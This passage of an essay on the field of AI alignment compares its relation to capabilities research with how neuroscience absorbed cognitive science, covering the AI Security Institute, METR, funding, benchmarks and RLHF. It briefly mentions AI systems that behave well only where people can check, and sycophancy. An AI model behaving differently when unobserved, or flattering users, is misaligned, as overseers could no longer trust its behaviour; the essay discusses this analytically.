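Some organisations exist partly to keep expertise outside the companies. The AI Security Institute has the largest technical team in McAleese's table, with 50 people compared with Anthropic's 40. It grew out of a taskforce that the British government funded with £100 million in 2023. The institute tests new models, sometimes before release, and publishes free software for running such tests, which Wang's group used for one of their benchmarks. Its tests and software give it some influence over what counts as evidence.

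METR, a nonprofit in California, has 31 technical staff by the same count. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work on alignment at OpenAI. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

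Both organisations need companies' agreement to test unreleased models. Much of their work measures what AI systems can do, which is essential for knowing how dangerous the systems are but doesn't show how to align them. As a counterweight, they protect evidence about AI's dangers better than they protect alignment research. University groups and small nonprofits are probably the more important outsiders for alignment, and most of those in the table have fewer than 15 people.

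### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| Sign | Cognitive science and neuroscience | Alignment and capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Most authors had no neuroscience paper | Most counted staff are outside the four large companies, but companies' AI systems now do some of the research |
| Who pays | Health agencies, which already funded psychology | Companies, a few foundations and some governments; companies also own the best models |
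| Which questions people ask | "Where in the brain?" spread in imaging, less elsewhere | Theory has shrunk, while interpretability and testing have grown |
| What counts as evidence | Behaviour still counts, with brain data added | Public tests, many of which track ability, and private tests inside companies |
| Under what name | Departments added "brain" | "Safety" covers very different kinds of work |

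Control of the models is the most worrying entry in the right-hand column, much as funding was in the left. But some differences between the two cases matter more than any single row.

Neuroscientists also wanted to explain the mind, so when psychologists stopped working on a question about memory or reading, neuroscientists were usually glad to take it up. Capabilities researchers, by contrast, can succeed without answering alignment's questions. A company needs its systems to behave well enough for customers to pay, so it has good reason to fix the failures that customers notice, and RLHF fixes many of them. It has less reason to study a system that behaves well only where people can check. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) shows how safety and capability can diverge: by some safety standards GPT-5 is worse than GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, because it can help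 with things that GPT-2 could not. If capabilities research absorbed alignment, it would probably keep the parts that improve products, and the remaining questions might go unstudied.

Alignment and capabilities research also started out much closer together than cognitive science and neuroscience did. Many cognitive scientists had a principled reason to ignore the brain, and alignment researchers never had an equivalent reason to ignore machine learning. Some early alignment theorists worked apart from it, but RLHF came from people at a company that was building AI systems, two of whom went on to run alignment teams there. Much of alignment never had the independence that psychology arguably had in 1980, so the companies' share of its people and money can't show that it has been taken over. That share may only reflect where the field developed.

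The last difference is speed. Brain evidence took about 25 years to fill Anderson's textbook, which gave psychologists time to argue about it, retrain and sometimes change their minds. RLHF went from training a simulated backflip to training ChatGPT in five years. The link between benchmarks and ability is changing too. Ren and his co-authors noted that TruthfulQA tracked ability more closely among the stronger models they tested than it had among weaker ones, and they expected the same to happen with sycophancy.
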